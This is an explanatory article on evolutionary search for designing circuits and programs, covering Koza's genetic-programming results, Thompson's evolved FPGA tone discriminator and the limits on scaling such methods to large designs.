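# Evolving software and circuits without understanding them: what genetic algorithms have produced and why they scale poorly

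## How evolutionary search builds a program or circuit

Evolutionary search is a family of methods in which a computer varies a set of candidate designs, scores each one and keeps the better ones to vary again, for as many rounds as the available computing time allows. The best-known of these methods, the genetic algorithm, works on descriptions in a fixed format, typically strings of bits. Genetic programming applies the same procedure to programs, or to instructions for building a structure such as an electrical circuit. Researchers have used these methods to produce small circuits, antennas, short programs and repairs to existing code. Much of the appeal is that the user doesn't need to know how the finished design works, or even how to design it. If that were also true for large designs, evolution would be a way to get software that nobody knows how to write, including the software of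 advanced AI systems. Whether it is true depends mostly on how much computation the search needs, which in turn depends on the details of the procedure.

### The loop

Evolution needs copying, variation and selection, but no particular material to happen in. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand stories from the field, describe how a computer can supply all of it. It copies a data structure in memory, disturbs the copy at random, and applies a rule that decides which copies get copied again. In practice a run goes like this:

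1. The user chooses a representation, the format in which the search writes a candidate down and changes it.
2. The computer makes a first population, usually at random. Five hundred candidates is a common minimum, and many runs use thousands.
3. It evaluates every candidate. A fitness function gives each one a score, normally by running it on a set of test cases or in a simulator and comparing the result with what the user wanted.
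4. It selects parents. A popular rule, the tournament, draws a handful of candidates at random and takes the best of them. Mediocre candidates sometimes get through, which is deliberate: a population of near-identical copies has little left to combine.
5. It makes children. Mutation changes one parent at random, and crossover assembles a child from parts of two parents.
6. It returns to step 3 with the children as the new population. Each round is a generation, and ten to fifty generations is typical in genetic programming.
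7. It stops when a candidate scores well enough or the budget runs out, and hands over the best candidate so far. Nothing guarantees that this candidate is any good.

Step 3 takes the most computer time. The Stanford computer scientist John Koza reports in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010) that simulators used more than half of the computer time for most of the 76 successes he lists. Researchers therefore usually measure computing effort in evaluations, where one evaluation is one scoring of one candidate.

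The randomly generated circuits that begin an evolutionary search are crude. In one run that Koza describes, the goal was a filter that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the first population had a single working part, a capacitor connecting the signal to ground. The finished circuit was a ladder of seven rungs, each with an inductor and a capacitor to ground. According to Koza, the first circuit was so simple because several parts help only when their connections and values all suit one another, and the odds of this happening by chance shrink quickly with each added part.

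### Ways of writing a candidate down

Four formats cover most of the work in the field.

| Format | Tiny example | A possible mutation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bit string | 10110: of five resistors in a kit, fit the first, third and fourth | Flip the last bit; 10111 fits the fifth as well |
| Program tree | 1 + (x × x), stored as a plus sign with two branches, the number 1 and a product | Replace the branch "1" with a new random branch, such as x − 2 |
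| Instruction list | Set r to x; multiply r by x; add 1 to r | Change the last instruction to "add x to r" |
| Wiring graph | Gate 1 takes inputs a and b; gate 2 takes a and the output of gate 1 | Move gate 2's first input from a to b |

How crossover works depends on the format. With bit strings, it can cut both parents at the same place and join the pieces. For example, cutting 10110 and 01011 after the second bit can give 10011. With trees, it replaces a branch of one parent with a branch of the other. Suppose the user wants a formula that matches x² + x + 1 and scores candidates by their total error at 21 evenly spaced points from −1 to 1. The candidate 1 + (x × x) has an error of 11.0, and the candidate x + 1 has an error of 7.7. If crossover replaces one x in the first candidate with x + 1, the child is 1 + ((x + 1) × x), which multiplies out to the target and has no error. Other swaps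 between the same parents can produce a child worse than either. For example, replacing the product x × x with the 1 from x + 1 gives 1 + 1, which has an error of 17.98.

A format also has to keep programs and circuits valid after random edits. Most random changes to an ordinary program would stop it from running, so genetic programming usually uses small, purpose-built languages in which any piece fits into any slot. Designers of these languages redefine operations that could fail, for instance by making division by zero return 1. In wiring graphs, a common rule lets each gate take inputs only from earlier gates, so random rewiring cannot create a loop.

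Koza's group evolved trees of instructions for building a circuit, because circuits themselves are not shaped like trees. Each function in the tree performs one construction step, such as inserting a capacitor, splitting a connection into two parallel ones or joining two distant points. Together, the steps turn a minimal circuit, often a single wire, into a complete one, which a simulator then scores.

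### Exclusive-or from four NAND gates

One small example of the procedure is building an exclusive-or circuit from four NAND gates, with the fourth gate as the output. Exclusive-or outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A NAND gate outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

Each gate may take its two inputs from a, b or any earlier gate. There are 2 × 2 = 4 ways to wire the first gate, 3 × 3 = 9 for the second, 16 for the third and 25 for the fourth, for a total of 4 × 9 × 16 × 25 = 14,400 wirings. The fitness function runs a candidate on all four combinations of a and b and counts how many it gets right.

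Suppose the search has reached a parent with gates g1 = NAND(a, b), g2 = NAND(a, g1) and g3 = NAND(b, g1), plus an output gate that takes g2 as both inputs. The table compares this parent with two of its possible children, which differ from it only in the output gate's second input.

| a | b | Wanted | g1 | g2 | g3 | Parent: NAND(g2, g2) | Child: NAND(g2, g1) | Child: NAND(g2, g3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
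| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rows right | | | | | | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The parent scores 3 out of 4. Rewiring the second input to g1 lowers the score to 2, so the search discards that child and keeps the parent. Rewiring it to g3 instead raises the score to 4 out of 4, so the run ends.

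Only 32 of the 14,400 wirings compute exclusive-or, and all of them are the same circuit with its inputs or middle gates swapped, so a blind guess succeeds once in 450 tries. Of the 20 ways to move a single connection in this parent, two solve the problem, eleven leave the score at 3 and seven lower it. A random move therefore succeeds one time in ten, far more often than a blind guess, though this comparison slightly overstates evolution's advantage because the search first had to reach this parent.

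In the parent, g3 feeds nothing, so it adds nothing to the score. Six of the 20 possible changes rewire g3 and have no effect on the output, and a seventh, to g1, also happens to have none. Researchers call such changes neutral mutations. The winning step needed g3 to be in place already, although having it there had not improved the score before then.

A fifth gate would multiply the number of possible wirings by 36, and ten gates would allow about 1.6 × 10¹⁵. Each extra input doubles the number of rows in a full test.

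### What the user still has to know

The search did not rely on any understanding of why the circuit works. An engineer can work out afterwards that g2 outputs 0 only when a is 1 and b is 0, that g3 outputs 0 only when a is 0 and b is 1, and that the last gate outputs 1 when either g2 or g3 outputs 0. Evolution designs "without detailed understanding" in the sense that the user supplies building blocks and a test, from which the search produces the design.

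Even here, the user does a nontrivial part of the work. The user chose NAND gates, which can express any logic function, and allowed four of them; the task is impossible with three. The user also specified the correct output for every row of the truth table.

The size of that share is disputed for harder problems. Koza argues that it is small. Many of the successes he lists used whatever format engineers in the field already used: a table of surfaces and materials for a lens, a list of parts and connections for a circuit, a series of straight wire segments for an antenna. The lens format contains no laws of optics or designers' rules of thumb, but the simulator that scores each lens applies the laws of optics, and Koza himself names good simulators among the conditions that favour the method. Users don't need to know how to design a lens only because other people have fully worked out how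 to test one.

In *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Jones and colleagues describe their earlier work as a "clean hands" approach, meant to show how little the method needed. Runs started from a single wire and wasted evaluations on circuits with no connection to a power supply. For a commercial amplifier, the researchers put knowledge back in, partly to save computing by removing hopeless circuits early. They heavily penalised circuits that failed to connect to their inputs, outputs or power, or that drew absurd amounts of current, and they supplied useful groups of transistors as ready-made blocks. Their fitness function for the amplifier had 16 elements, measured using five separate test set-ups.

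Getting such a function right takes expertise. An amplifier should have high gain, low distortion and low bias (an unwanted constant shift in the signal). Koza and colleagues warn that if a user gives the three equal weight, a bare piece of wire immediately scores very well, because it adds no distortion or bias, even though it does not amplify. Almost any single change to the wire lowers its score, so the search can get stuck there, at a local optimum.

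Lehman and colleagues collected many cases in which a search found solutions that passed the test but did not do what the user intended. In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or a snake-like crawl. At first he got tall, rigid bodies that scored well by falling over, so he had to let each creature settle before scoring began. In another project, evolution produced a lens system that beat earlier solutions by a factor of two and met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The users did not need to know how to build a solution, but they had to know enough to recognize a wrong one and fix the test.

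### Origins and early expectations

Koza traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1948 listed "genetical or evolutionary search" as one of three routes to machine intelligence, alongside logic-driven search and a "cultural search" through accumulated knowledge. Two years later, Turing compared the structure of a learning machine to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He did not have a population or anything like crossover in mind. He expected the process to be faster than natural evolution because an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could choose a change to fix it. Random mutation lacks this advantage, and researchers have recently tried to recover some of it by having language models write the changes.

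Richard Friedberg experimented with random changes to machine-language programs in 1958, but the modern method owes more to John Holland. His 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* formally described genetic search that recombines parts of candidates in a population. Holland's genetic algorithm worked on fixed-length strings, each encoding a solution. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* explains that in genetic programming, each candidate is a program that runs as the solution without being decoded.

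To evolve programs instead of strings, Nichael Cramer first devised a language in 1985 in which a program was a list of statements. According to the notes in William Langdon's bibliography of the field, crossover caused problems in that language, so Cramer nested the statements inside one another to make trees and had crossover exchange whole branches. With trees he evolved programs that multiply two numbers, and did so 72% more often than in his control sample. Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* argued that virtually every problem in artificial intelligence amounts to a search for a computer program, and that genetic programming is a successful way to conduct that search.

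Koza also expected faster computers to solve harder problems. Between 1987 and 2002 his group used five successive computer systems, the last 13,900 times as fast as the first. The first solved only toy problems. The other four yielded 2, 12, 2 and 12 "human-competitive" results, his label for a machine result that meets at least one of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention. A 28.8-day run on the last machine led to two control engineering inventions that were new enough to patent. According to Koza, each tenfold increase in computing power had brought a better kind of result, from solutions to toy problems up to new inventions. In 2010 he calculated that if computing power kept doubling every 18 months, an 80-hour circuit run would take about 48 minutes a decade later and 48 seconds a decade after that, and he expected a growing number of more complex results.

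This record is suggestive, but it comes from one group, which chose its own targets and changed its methods along the way. It therefore cannot separate the effect of faster machines from that of better technique or bolder choices of problem, and Koza claims only a broad correlation. The same figures can also be read less favorably. At one doubling every 18 months, a tenfold gain in computing takes about five years, so exponential growth in computing produced only one step at a time.

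Koza and colleagues were also optimistic because all 11 of their full runs on six recently patented circuits had succeeded, which suggested to them that existing techniques were nowhere near their limit. But they recognized that testing circuits to commercial standards would take much more computation. A real amplifier might have to work from −40 °C to 105 °C, on a weak battery as well as a fresh one, and with components that vary from their nominal values. Testing every combination of three temperatures, three supply voltages and three grades of component would require 27 simulations per evaluation.

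## Case reports: circuits designed in simulation

Koza's best-known results are analog circuits, which process continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros. They are a fairly demanding test because a designer has to choose the parts and how they connect (the topology), and then a value for every part (the sizing). In the 1990s engineers still did most of this by hand, and some called it more an art than a science. *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, by Koza, Bennett and colleagues, describes a search that found both the topology and the sizing at once.

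### Growing a filter from a wire

Every candidate grows from the same starter circuit. For a filter, this has a signal source, a resistor on the source side, a load resistor at the output and two plain wires that the candidate's program tree can change. Each construction instruction in the tree changes one wire or component, often by adding new parts. Instructions further down can change those parts again, until an "end" instruction ends the branch. Each component instruction also includes a short calculation, made of additions, subtractions and random constants, that sets the component's value on a logarithmic scale covering ten orders of magnitude. A mutation can therefore adjust one value or rebuild half the circuit, depending on where in the tree it occurs.

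SPICE, a standard circuit simulator with 217,000 lines of code, then works out how the finished circuit behaves.

One of the group's targets was a filter that passes frequencies below 1,000 Hz and blocks those above 2,000 Hz, using only inductors and capacitors. SPICE calculated the output at 101 frequencies from 1 Hz to 100,000 Hz. Below 1,000 Hz the ideal output was 1 volt, and anything from 0.97 to 1 volt was acceptable. Above 2,000 Hz the ideal was zero, and anything up to a thousandth of a volt was acceptable. The fitness function ignored the five frequencies between 1,000 and 2,000 Hz, multiplied unacceptable deviations by ten and added up all the deviations, so a lower score was better. Circuits that SPICE could not simulate, a large majority of the first population, received a penalty of 100 million.

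The population of 640,000 was divided among 64 processors, each of which bred its own 10,000 candidates and sent 2% of them to each of its four neighbours every generation. In generation 32 of one run, the search reached a seven-rung ladder like the one in Koza's example, with a score of 0.00781 and an acceptable output at every frequency that counted. This took about 21 million evaluations, including the first population. A second, commercial simulator confirmed the result. Bennett, Koza and colleagues report in *Building a Parallel Computer System for $18,000 that Performs a Half Peta-Flop* that a run that produced this type of ladder took 138 minutes of machine time.

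Other runs on the same problem found two more topologies that engineers already knew. One was the elliptic filter, which Wilhelm Cauer patented in the 1930s and which improved significantly on earlier ladder designs. To get a high-pass filter, the group changed only the fitness function. By generation 27 the search had swapped the positions of the inductors and capacitors, as an engineer would have done.

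The group also tried four harder problems with other components. It evolved a square-root circuit with 36 transistors and a circuit that steers a robot to any point in close to the least possible time. The robot took a total of 1.541 hours to reach 72 test destinations, compared with a known optimum of 1.518 hours. It must first veer away from some destinations to reach them quickly, and the evolved circuit made it do so although the fitness function included nothing about this maneuver. The group got satisfactory circuits for all six problems on the first or second run.

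### What the patent count measures

By the end of 2003, Koza's group had counted 21 previously patented inventions that genetic programming had reproduced. In 11 cases the evolved design infringed the patent, and in the other 10 it did the same job in a different way. Six of the 21 were analog circuits patented in 2000 or 2001. Koza, Keane and colleagues report in *Human-Competitive Evolvable Hardware Created by Means of Genetic Programming* (2006) that they gave the search no starting design, topology or number of parts for these six.

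Koza's 2010 list of human-competitive results is broader, with 76 entries from many research groups on subjects from quantum algorithms to software repair. The standard for inclusion varies a good deal. One entry is a soccer-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs.

Patents are a useful benchmark because an examiner with no stake in genetic programming judged each invention to be new and non-obvious. But the examiner of George Campbell's 1917 ladder filter compared it with what engineers knew at the time. Koza's group knew that its specification was achievable and its parts were sufficient, and it had a simulator, which Campbell lacked. Reproducing Campbell's filter shows that the search can find a good design for a well-posed problem, but it is much weaker evidence that the search could have done his original work.

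The 21 entries also vary in scope. Four are whole families of inventions, such as amplifiers, on which inventors hold hundreds of patents. The group had to judge what counted as a match. *Synthesis of a Crossover Filter*, for example, compares an evolved circuit with the text of Otto Zobel's 1925 patent for separating ordinary telephone frequencies from higher ones.

For 10 of the 15 twentieth-century inventions, the evolved circuit infringed the original patent, but this happened for only one of the six newer circuits. Koza's group also evolved lenses to match six patents, and again only one infringed. His explanation is that a specification usually has many solutions, and nothing in the search favors the one a human thought of. Some of the alternatives performed better than the patented designs on important measures. Popular Science's *John Koza Has Built Invention Machine* (2006) reports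 that one evolved eyepiece had a field of view 10 degrees wider than the patented design's 55 degrees. This is good evidence that the search wasn't just recovering answers its users had built in. However, the evolved designs only had to meet the requirements in the fitness function, and Koza concedes that these generally leave out some of what the original inventor had in mind.

### What the extra computing bought

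Koza claimed that each tenfold increase in computing brought a better kind of result. His claim covers five increases, of which four came from new machines and the last came from the 28.8-day run.

Bennett and colleagues list 23 successful runs, all but one on the same 64-processor machine. On average, a run took 33 million evaluations and 3.5 days. The ladder filter used 0.042 petacycles (a petacycle is 10¹⁵ processor cycles), the elliptic filter 0.276 and a voltage reference circuit 11.4. The six circuits with patents from 2000 and 2001 came later, on a faster machine, and took about 100 petacycles each, some 2,400 times as many as the ladder filter.

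Those later runs lasted 3.3 days, almost the same as the earlier average, although the new machine was 68 times as fast. The group seems to have picked problems that its current machine could solve in a few days. If so, the record supports the modest version of Koza's claim, that genetic programming can make good use of more computing. It is little help in estimating how much more computing a somewhat harder circuit would need, because nobody measured the difficulty of the circuits separately from the computing used to evolve them.

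### How much the engineers supplied

Koza and colleagues write that they used no significant knowledge of electrical engineering for the low-pass filter, and they list Kirchhoff's laws and Laplace transforms among the things they left out. The instructions in the tree fit that description, but SPICE applies Kirchhoff's laws to every candidate. The group also chose the components for each problem. They supplied inductors and capacitors for the filters, and transistors with connections to a power supply for the amplifier. Someone facing a new kind of problem may not know which parts it needs. The low-pass filter had to match the performance of a fifth-order elliptic filter, a standard design, so the group already knew that a small solution existed. The high-pass result is harder to discount because the group changed only the fitness function.

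Thanwa Sripramong's 2001 thesis gives a rough idea of how much such knowledge reduces the search. *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (Koza, Jones and colleagues, 2004) reproduces the figures. Sripramong evolved transistor amplifiers with and without a small library of standard subcircuits. Without the library, a run was still unfinished after 200 generations and 2 million candidates. Three runs with it ended after 80,000 to 95,000 candidates. The library thus reduced the number of candidates by a factor of more than 20, about the same as the speedup from the largest of Koza's hardware upgrades. The ratio is only approximate because there were few runs and their population sizes differed.

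### Why industry mostly did without it

The 2004 talk acknowledges that the fitness functions for the earlier circuits rarely had more than four elements. They ignored the variations in temperature, supply voltage and components that a commercial product must withstand. They also ignored the chip's layout and its parasitics, the unwanted capacitance and resistance that real wiring adds. Parasitics are a particular concern because an evolutionary search can produce circuits that depend on them, as Adrian Thompson's search on a physical chip appears to have done.

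The group gave up its "clean hands" approach for the LM124, a commercial amplifier with 13 transistors that multiplies a signal by 100,000. Besides supplying ready-made blocks, the group proposed to hard-wire a standard first stage and protect it from mutation. The talk's results come from an easier version of the problem, with an amplification of 100. The best circuit, from generation 120, had about 20 transistors.

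Evidence that industry adopted the method is thin. Kannappan, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners*, tabulate the 42 winners of the field's annual prize for human-competitive results from 2004 to 2013. Academia alone produced 33 of them, and six came from government bodies. Only three are listed with industry as a setting, and one of those is Koza's lens work. If many companies had been designing circuits this way, a few more would probably have appeared among the winners, although a prize list is not a survey and a company may keep a profitable method secret.

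The way engineers work was probably a bigger obstacle than cost. The 2004 talk suggests that practising engineers don't start from first principles. They reuse circuits whose behaviour they already know, whereas they would still have to test an evolved circuit on everything the fitness function left out. Popular Science reports that Koza's circuits took between a day and a month to evolve, with an electricity bill of more than $3,000 a month, which a chip company could easily afford.

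### Digital circuits and sorting networks

Digital designers can avoid some of this trouble. Logic gates output only 0 or 1, so a truth table completely defines what a circuit should compute. The standard evolutionary method for these circuits is Cartesian genetic programming, which Julian Miller and Peter Thomson introduced in 1999. Karel Slaný describes each candidate as a directed graph whose maximum size is fixed by a grid of columns and rows.

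The computer stores this graph as a list of whole numbers. For each node, the list gives a code for the node's function and the numbers of the nodes that supply its inputs. The last entries are the numbers of the nodes that supply the circuit's outputs. In the exclusive-or circuit from the worked example, inputs a and b are numbered 0 and 1, and the four gates are numbered 2 to 5. Every gate is a NAND, so the function codes can be left out. The list is then 0 1, 0 2, 1 2, 3 4, followed by 5 for the output.

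Most users omit crossover. One parent produces a few mutated children, typically four, and the best child replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. Because a child with an equal score can replace its parent, the search can keep rewiring gates whose outputs are unused, like g3 in the worked example, until one of them becomes useful. Miller and his colleagues used this method to evolve multipliers for numbers of up to four bits, some with fewer gates than conventional designs.

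Genetic algorithms have also been applied to another digital problem, the design of sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the values on two wires and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. In 1990 Danny Hillis, who had designed a massively parallel computer called the Connection Machine, searched for short networks that sort 16 values. The best human design, by Milton Green, had 60 comparators. When Hillis evolved only the networks, the best result had 65. He then evolved the test cases as well, rewarding those that exposed errors in the current networks, and got down to 61. Evolution designed only part of each network, because Hillis gave every candidate the 32 opening comparators that the best human designs shared.

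Hillis later wrote that he had examined the evolved sorting programs and did not understand them. He had no simpler explanation of how they worked than the instructions themselves.

Other searches matched or beat human designs at smaller sizes. Koza's group evolved a network that sorts seven values with 16 comparators. Bennett and colleagues also cite Hugues Juillé's 1995 network for 13 values, which was smaller than the best one in Donald Knuth's 1973 reference book. Finding it took about 8 × 10¹³ operations.

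These researchers could check that a network worked without understanding it. If a network correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones, it correctly sorts every list of any values. There are 8,192 lists of zeros and ones for 13 wires and 65,536 for 16 wires, so a computer can try them all.

### The growth of a complete test

A complete test makes it safe to use a circuit that nobody understands, but the test quickly comes to take too long as circuits grow. A circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers has 2n input wires, so its truth table has 2²ⁿ rows. The table below assumes a computer that checks a billion rows per second and a search of 21 million evaluations, the same number as for the low-pass filter.

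| Bits per number | Rows | One complete test | 21 million complete tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 256 | 0.26 microseconds | 5 seconds |
| 8 | 65,536 | 66 microseconds | 23 minutes |
| 16 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4.3 seconds | 2.9 years |
| 32 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years | 12 billion years |

Each extra bit per number makes the test four times as long. If computers double in speed every 18 months, as Koza assumed, it takes three years of progress to offset one extra bit. That estimate doesn't include the extra candidates that a search for a bigger circuit has to try.

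Testing only a sample of the rows is faster but unreliable, because a digital circuit can be right on one row and wrong on the next. If an 8-bit multiplier is wrong on a single row, a test of 1,000 different rows chosen at random will miss the error 98.5% of the time. The analog filters had less of this problem. A filter's output normally changes smoothly from one frequency to the next, so testing 101 well-spaced frequencies reveals most of its behavior between them.

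### Proofs and deliberate errors

Engineers can often show that two circuits agree without checking every row of the truth table. In formal equivalence checking, they feed the same inputs to both circuits and connect each pair of corresponding outputs to an exclusive-or gate. A program called a SAT solver then searches for an input that makes any of those gates output 1. If it proves that none exists, the circuits agree on every row. This still takes exponential time in the worst case, and multipliers are known to be hard for these solvers. But a mutated child shares most of its wiring with its parent, so comparing the two is often quick.

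Zdenek Vasicek and Lukas Sekanina, at Brno University of Technology, built such a check into Cartesian genetic programming. Kannappan and colleagues list a verification algorithm for evolvable hardware that used this form of genetic programming among the 2011 prizewinners. By 2015 Vasicek was applying the approach to circuits with hundreds of inputs and thousands of gates. A truth table for even 100 inputs would have about 10³⁰ rows.

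This kind of search needs a correct circuit to start from. Knowing only that two circuits differ does not show how close a wrong circuit is to being right, so the solver's result cannot guide a random circuit towards a correct one. The search can remove gates from a circuit that already works, using the solver to reject any change that breaks it. The record of thousands of gates is therefore for improving human designs, and does not show how large a circuit evolution can invent. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes the changes, also edited a working circuit when it simplified part of a chip.

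The other remedy is to accept a circuit that is slightly wrong. Image processing and neural networks can often tolerate small arithmetic errors, and an approximate multiplier can be smaller and use less power than an exact one. For example, when two 2-bit numbers are multiplied, only 3 × 3 = 9 needs a fourth output bit. A circuit that returns 7 for this product and the correct answer for the other 15 input combinations needs only four AND gates and an OR gate, whereas the textbook design for an exact multiplier has eight gates.

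Evolutionary search suits this problem well because the size of the error provides a graded score, and because users want a range of designs that trade accuracy against size and power. Sekanina, Vasicek and their colleagues used Cartesian genetic programming to build EvoApprox, a library that began with several hundred approximate 8-bit adders and multipliers. Testing an 8-bit circuit on every possible input takes little computation, so the library can give exact error figures for each circuit. For larger circuits, a solver can instead prove that the error never exceeds a chosen limit. In 2017 Milan Ceska and colleagues, also at Brno, used such proofs to evolve approximate 32-bit multipliers, starting from exact multipliers that people had designed.

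## Case reports: a chip and antennas tested in the physical world

Koza's group scored its analog circuits in a simulator. In intrinsic evolution, the search instead loads each candidate onto a real chip and measures its output. The search can then use physical effects that simulators don't model, but the finished circuit may depend on them.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

*Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) gives the reasoning behind the best-known experiment of this kind. To keep a complex circuit manageable and easier to analyse, engineers divide it into parts that interact as little as possible, and usually make all the parts change state together on the tick of a clock. A search that only measures behaviour doesn't need these rules, so the paper proposes dropping them.

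Adrian Thompson describes the result in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He used a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a chip with a grid of small logic cells. Bits in the chip's memory set each cell's function and connections. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the XC6216's 64 × 64 cells. Eighteen bits per cell set its function and the signals it passed to its four neighbours, so 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. Any string of 1,800 bits was safe to load, because no setting could connect two outputs together and damage the chip.

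The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, outputting a steady 5 volts for one and a steady 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the input lasts 100,000 or 1,000,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought 100 such cells could not do this.

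The search was a fairly ordinary genetic algorithm with a population of 50 random strings. Each generation kept the best string unchanged and made 49 children, using crossover 70% of the time and mutating an average of 2.7 bits per child. To evaluate a candidate, the computer loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the average output voltage during each. The score was the size of the difference between the two tones' averages.

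Earlier experiments that checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1 had failed, and Thompson concluded that the score must register very small improvements. The search also got stuck on a circuit that simply connected the input to the output, like the bare wire in Koza's amplifier problem. This circuit scored a little above zero because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones. Thompson corrected for this by weighting the two averages with constants that differ by 0.7%.

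| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | A copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high parts |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz; still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz; still a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with irregular waveforms |
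| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz; high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct for both tones, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no visible spikes |

By generation 1,400, the neat output of generation 1,100 had disappeared. That output copied the square wave of one tone, which averages about 2.5 volts, and stayed at 5 volts for the other, so the difference between the two averages was only half the largest possible. Untidy signals could score better if they were mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Which tone produced the high output later switched, but this didn't affect the score because it ignored the sign of the difference.

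Thompson let the run continue for about another thousand generations without visible change. The whole run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent playing tones. Testing 50 circuits per generation for five seconds each over 5,000 generations takes 14.5 days. The run required about 250,000 evaluations, compared with 21 million for Koza's low-pass filter.

### How much of it anyone could explain

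Thompson first traced every path that could carry a signal to the output, which eliminated about half the cells and wires. A program then picked cells at random, froze each one's output at 0 or 1, and left it frozen if the score did not fall. With some help from Thompson, who watched an oscilloscope for rare spikes, the program reduced the working circuit to 32 cells.

Some cells that Thompson could not freeze had no path to the output. Freezing one of them made the circuit perform much worse, although no other cell used that cell's output. He suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

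The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the chip had experienced during the search. The output became slightly unsteady for the 10 kHz tone when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, and for the 1 kHz tone when he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows.

He also loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7% there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and further evolution restored perfect performance within 100 more generations. The best circuit also worked less well on another chip of the same model, so its performance depended partly on the particular piece of silicon on which it evolved.

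Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later analysed the circuit with power measurements, extra probes, a simulation and a copy built from separate chips. They found that the output changes only when the input drops from high to low, and that it depends on how long the input was high just before the drop, which is 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone. Strangely, the circuit appears to do nothing while the input is high. Its feedback loops settle into a fixed state within a few tens of nanoseconds, and none of the measurements detected any activity after that until the input dropped. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output is correct for the length of the pulse.

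They could explain the second half of the process. When the input drops, one group of cells begins to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation vary with the length of the pulse. The other cells turn this difference into a steady output, relying on precise delays in the connections from the first group. The unconnected cells that influence the circuit can do so because they all lie on or beside those connections.

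Thompson and Layzell couldn't explain how the chip retains the length of the pulse while the circuit is inactive. They guessed that an unidentified stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges. Neither the simulation nor the copy reproduced the effect. They understood most of the circuit, but not the part that measures time, which was the hard part of the task.

### An oscillator that received radio

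*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an experiment in which the search also used the rest of the laboratory. Layzell had built a board whose programmable switches could connect plug-in components in any combination. He used it to evolve 25 kHz oscillators from ten transistors, without the capacitor that normally sets an oscillator's frequency.

Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation could not guide the early search. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of any output, even noise. Ten of the 20 runs then produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

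Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. Layzell had not supplied a radio receiver or listed radio waves as a possible input. Giving credit for noise had got the search started, but it also made this outcome possible.

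Some of the real oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains. They worked again after being reloaded, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the board's switches in the original order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because it gave them a path to ground.

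### Why this work stalled

The evolved circuits were unsuitable for manufacturing because each worked on only one copy of a chip, and sometimes only in one room.

Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) reports that he later built such a controlled test environment, which he called the Evolvatron. He wrote about the problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

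This approach penalises candidates that rely on the peculiarities of one chip, but those peculiarities are part of what the search was supposed to use. A circuit that works on all ten chips can rely only on properties they share. Bird and Layzell similarly argue that constraints in general make evolved circuits easier to understand but give up the possible advantages of unconventional design. Thompson also acknowledged that no test could include every combination of conditions.

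Shortly after the tone experiment, Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 family. Xilinx had published what each configuration bit did, so a researcher could let a search change any of them. Manufacturers moved away from this for reasons of cost and security, and began to encrypt the configuration files. By 2012 Clarke was asking in EE Times, *Whatever happened to evolvable hardware?*

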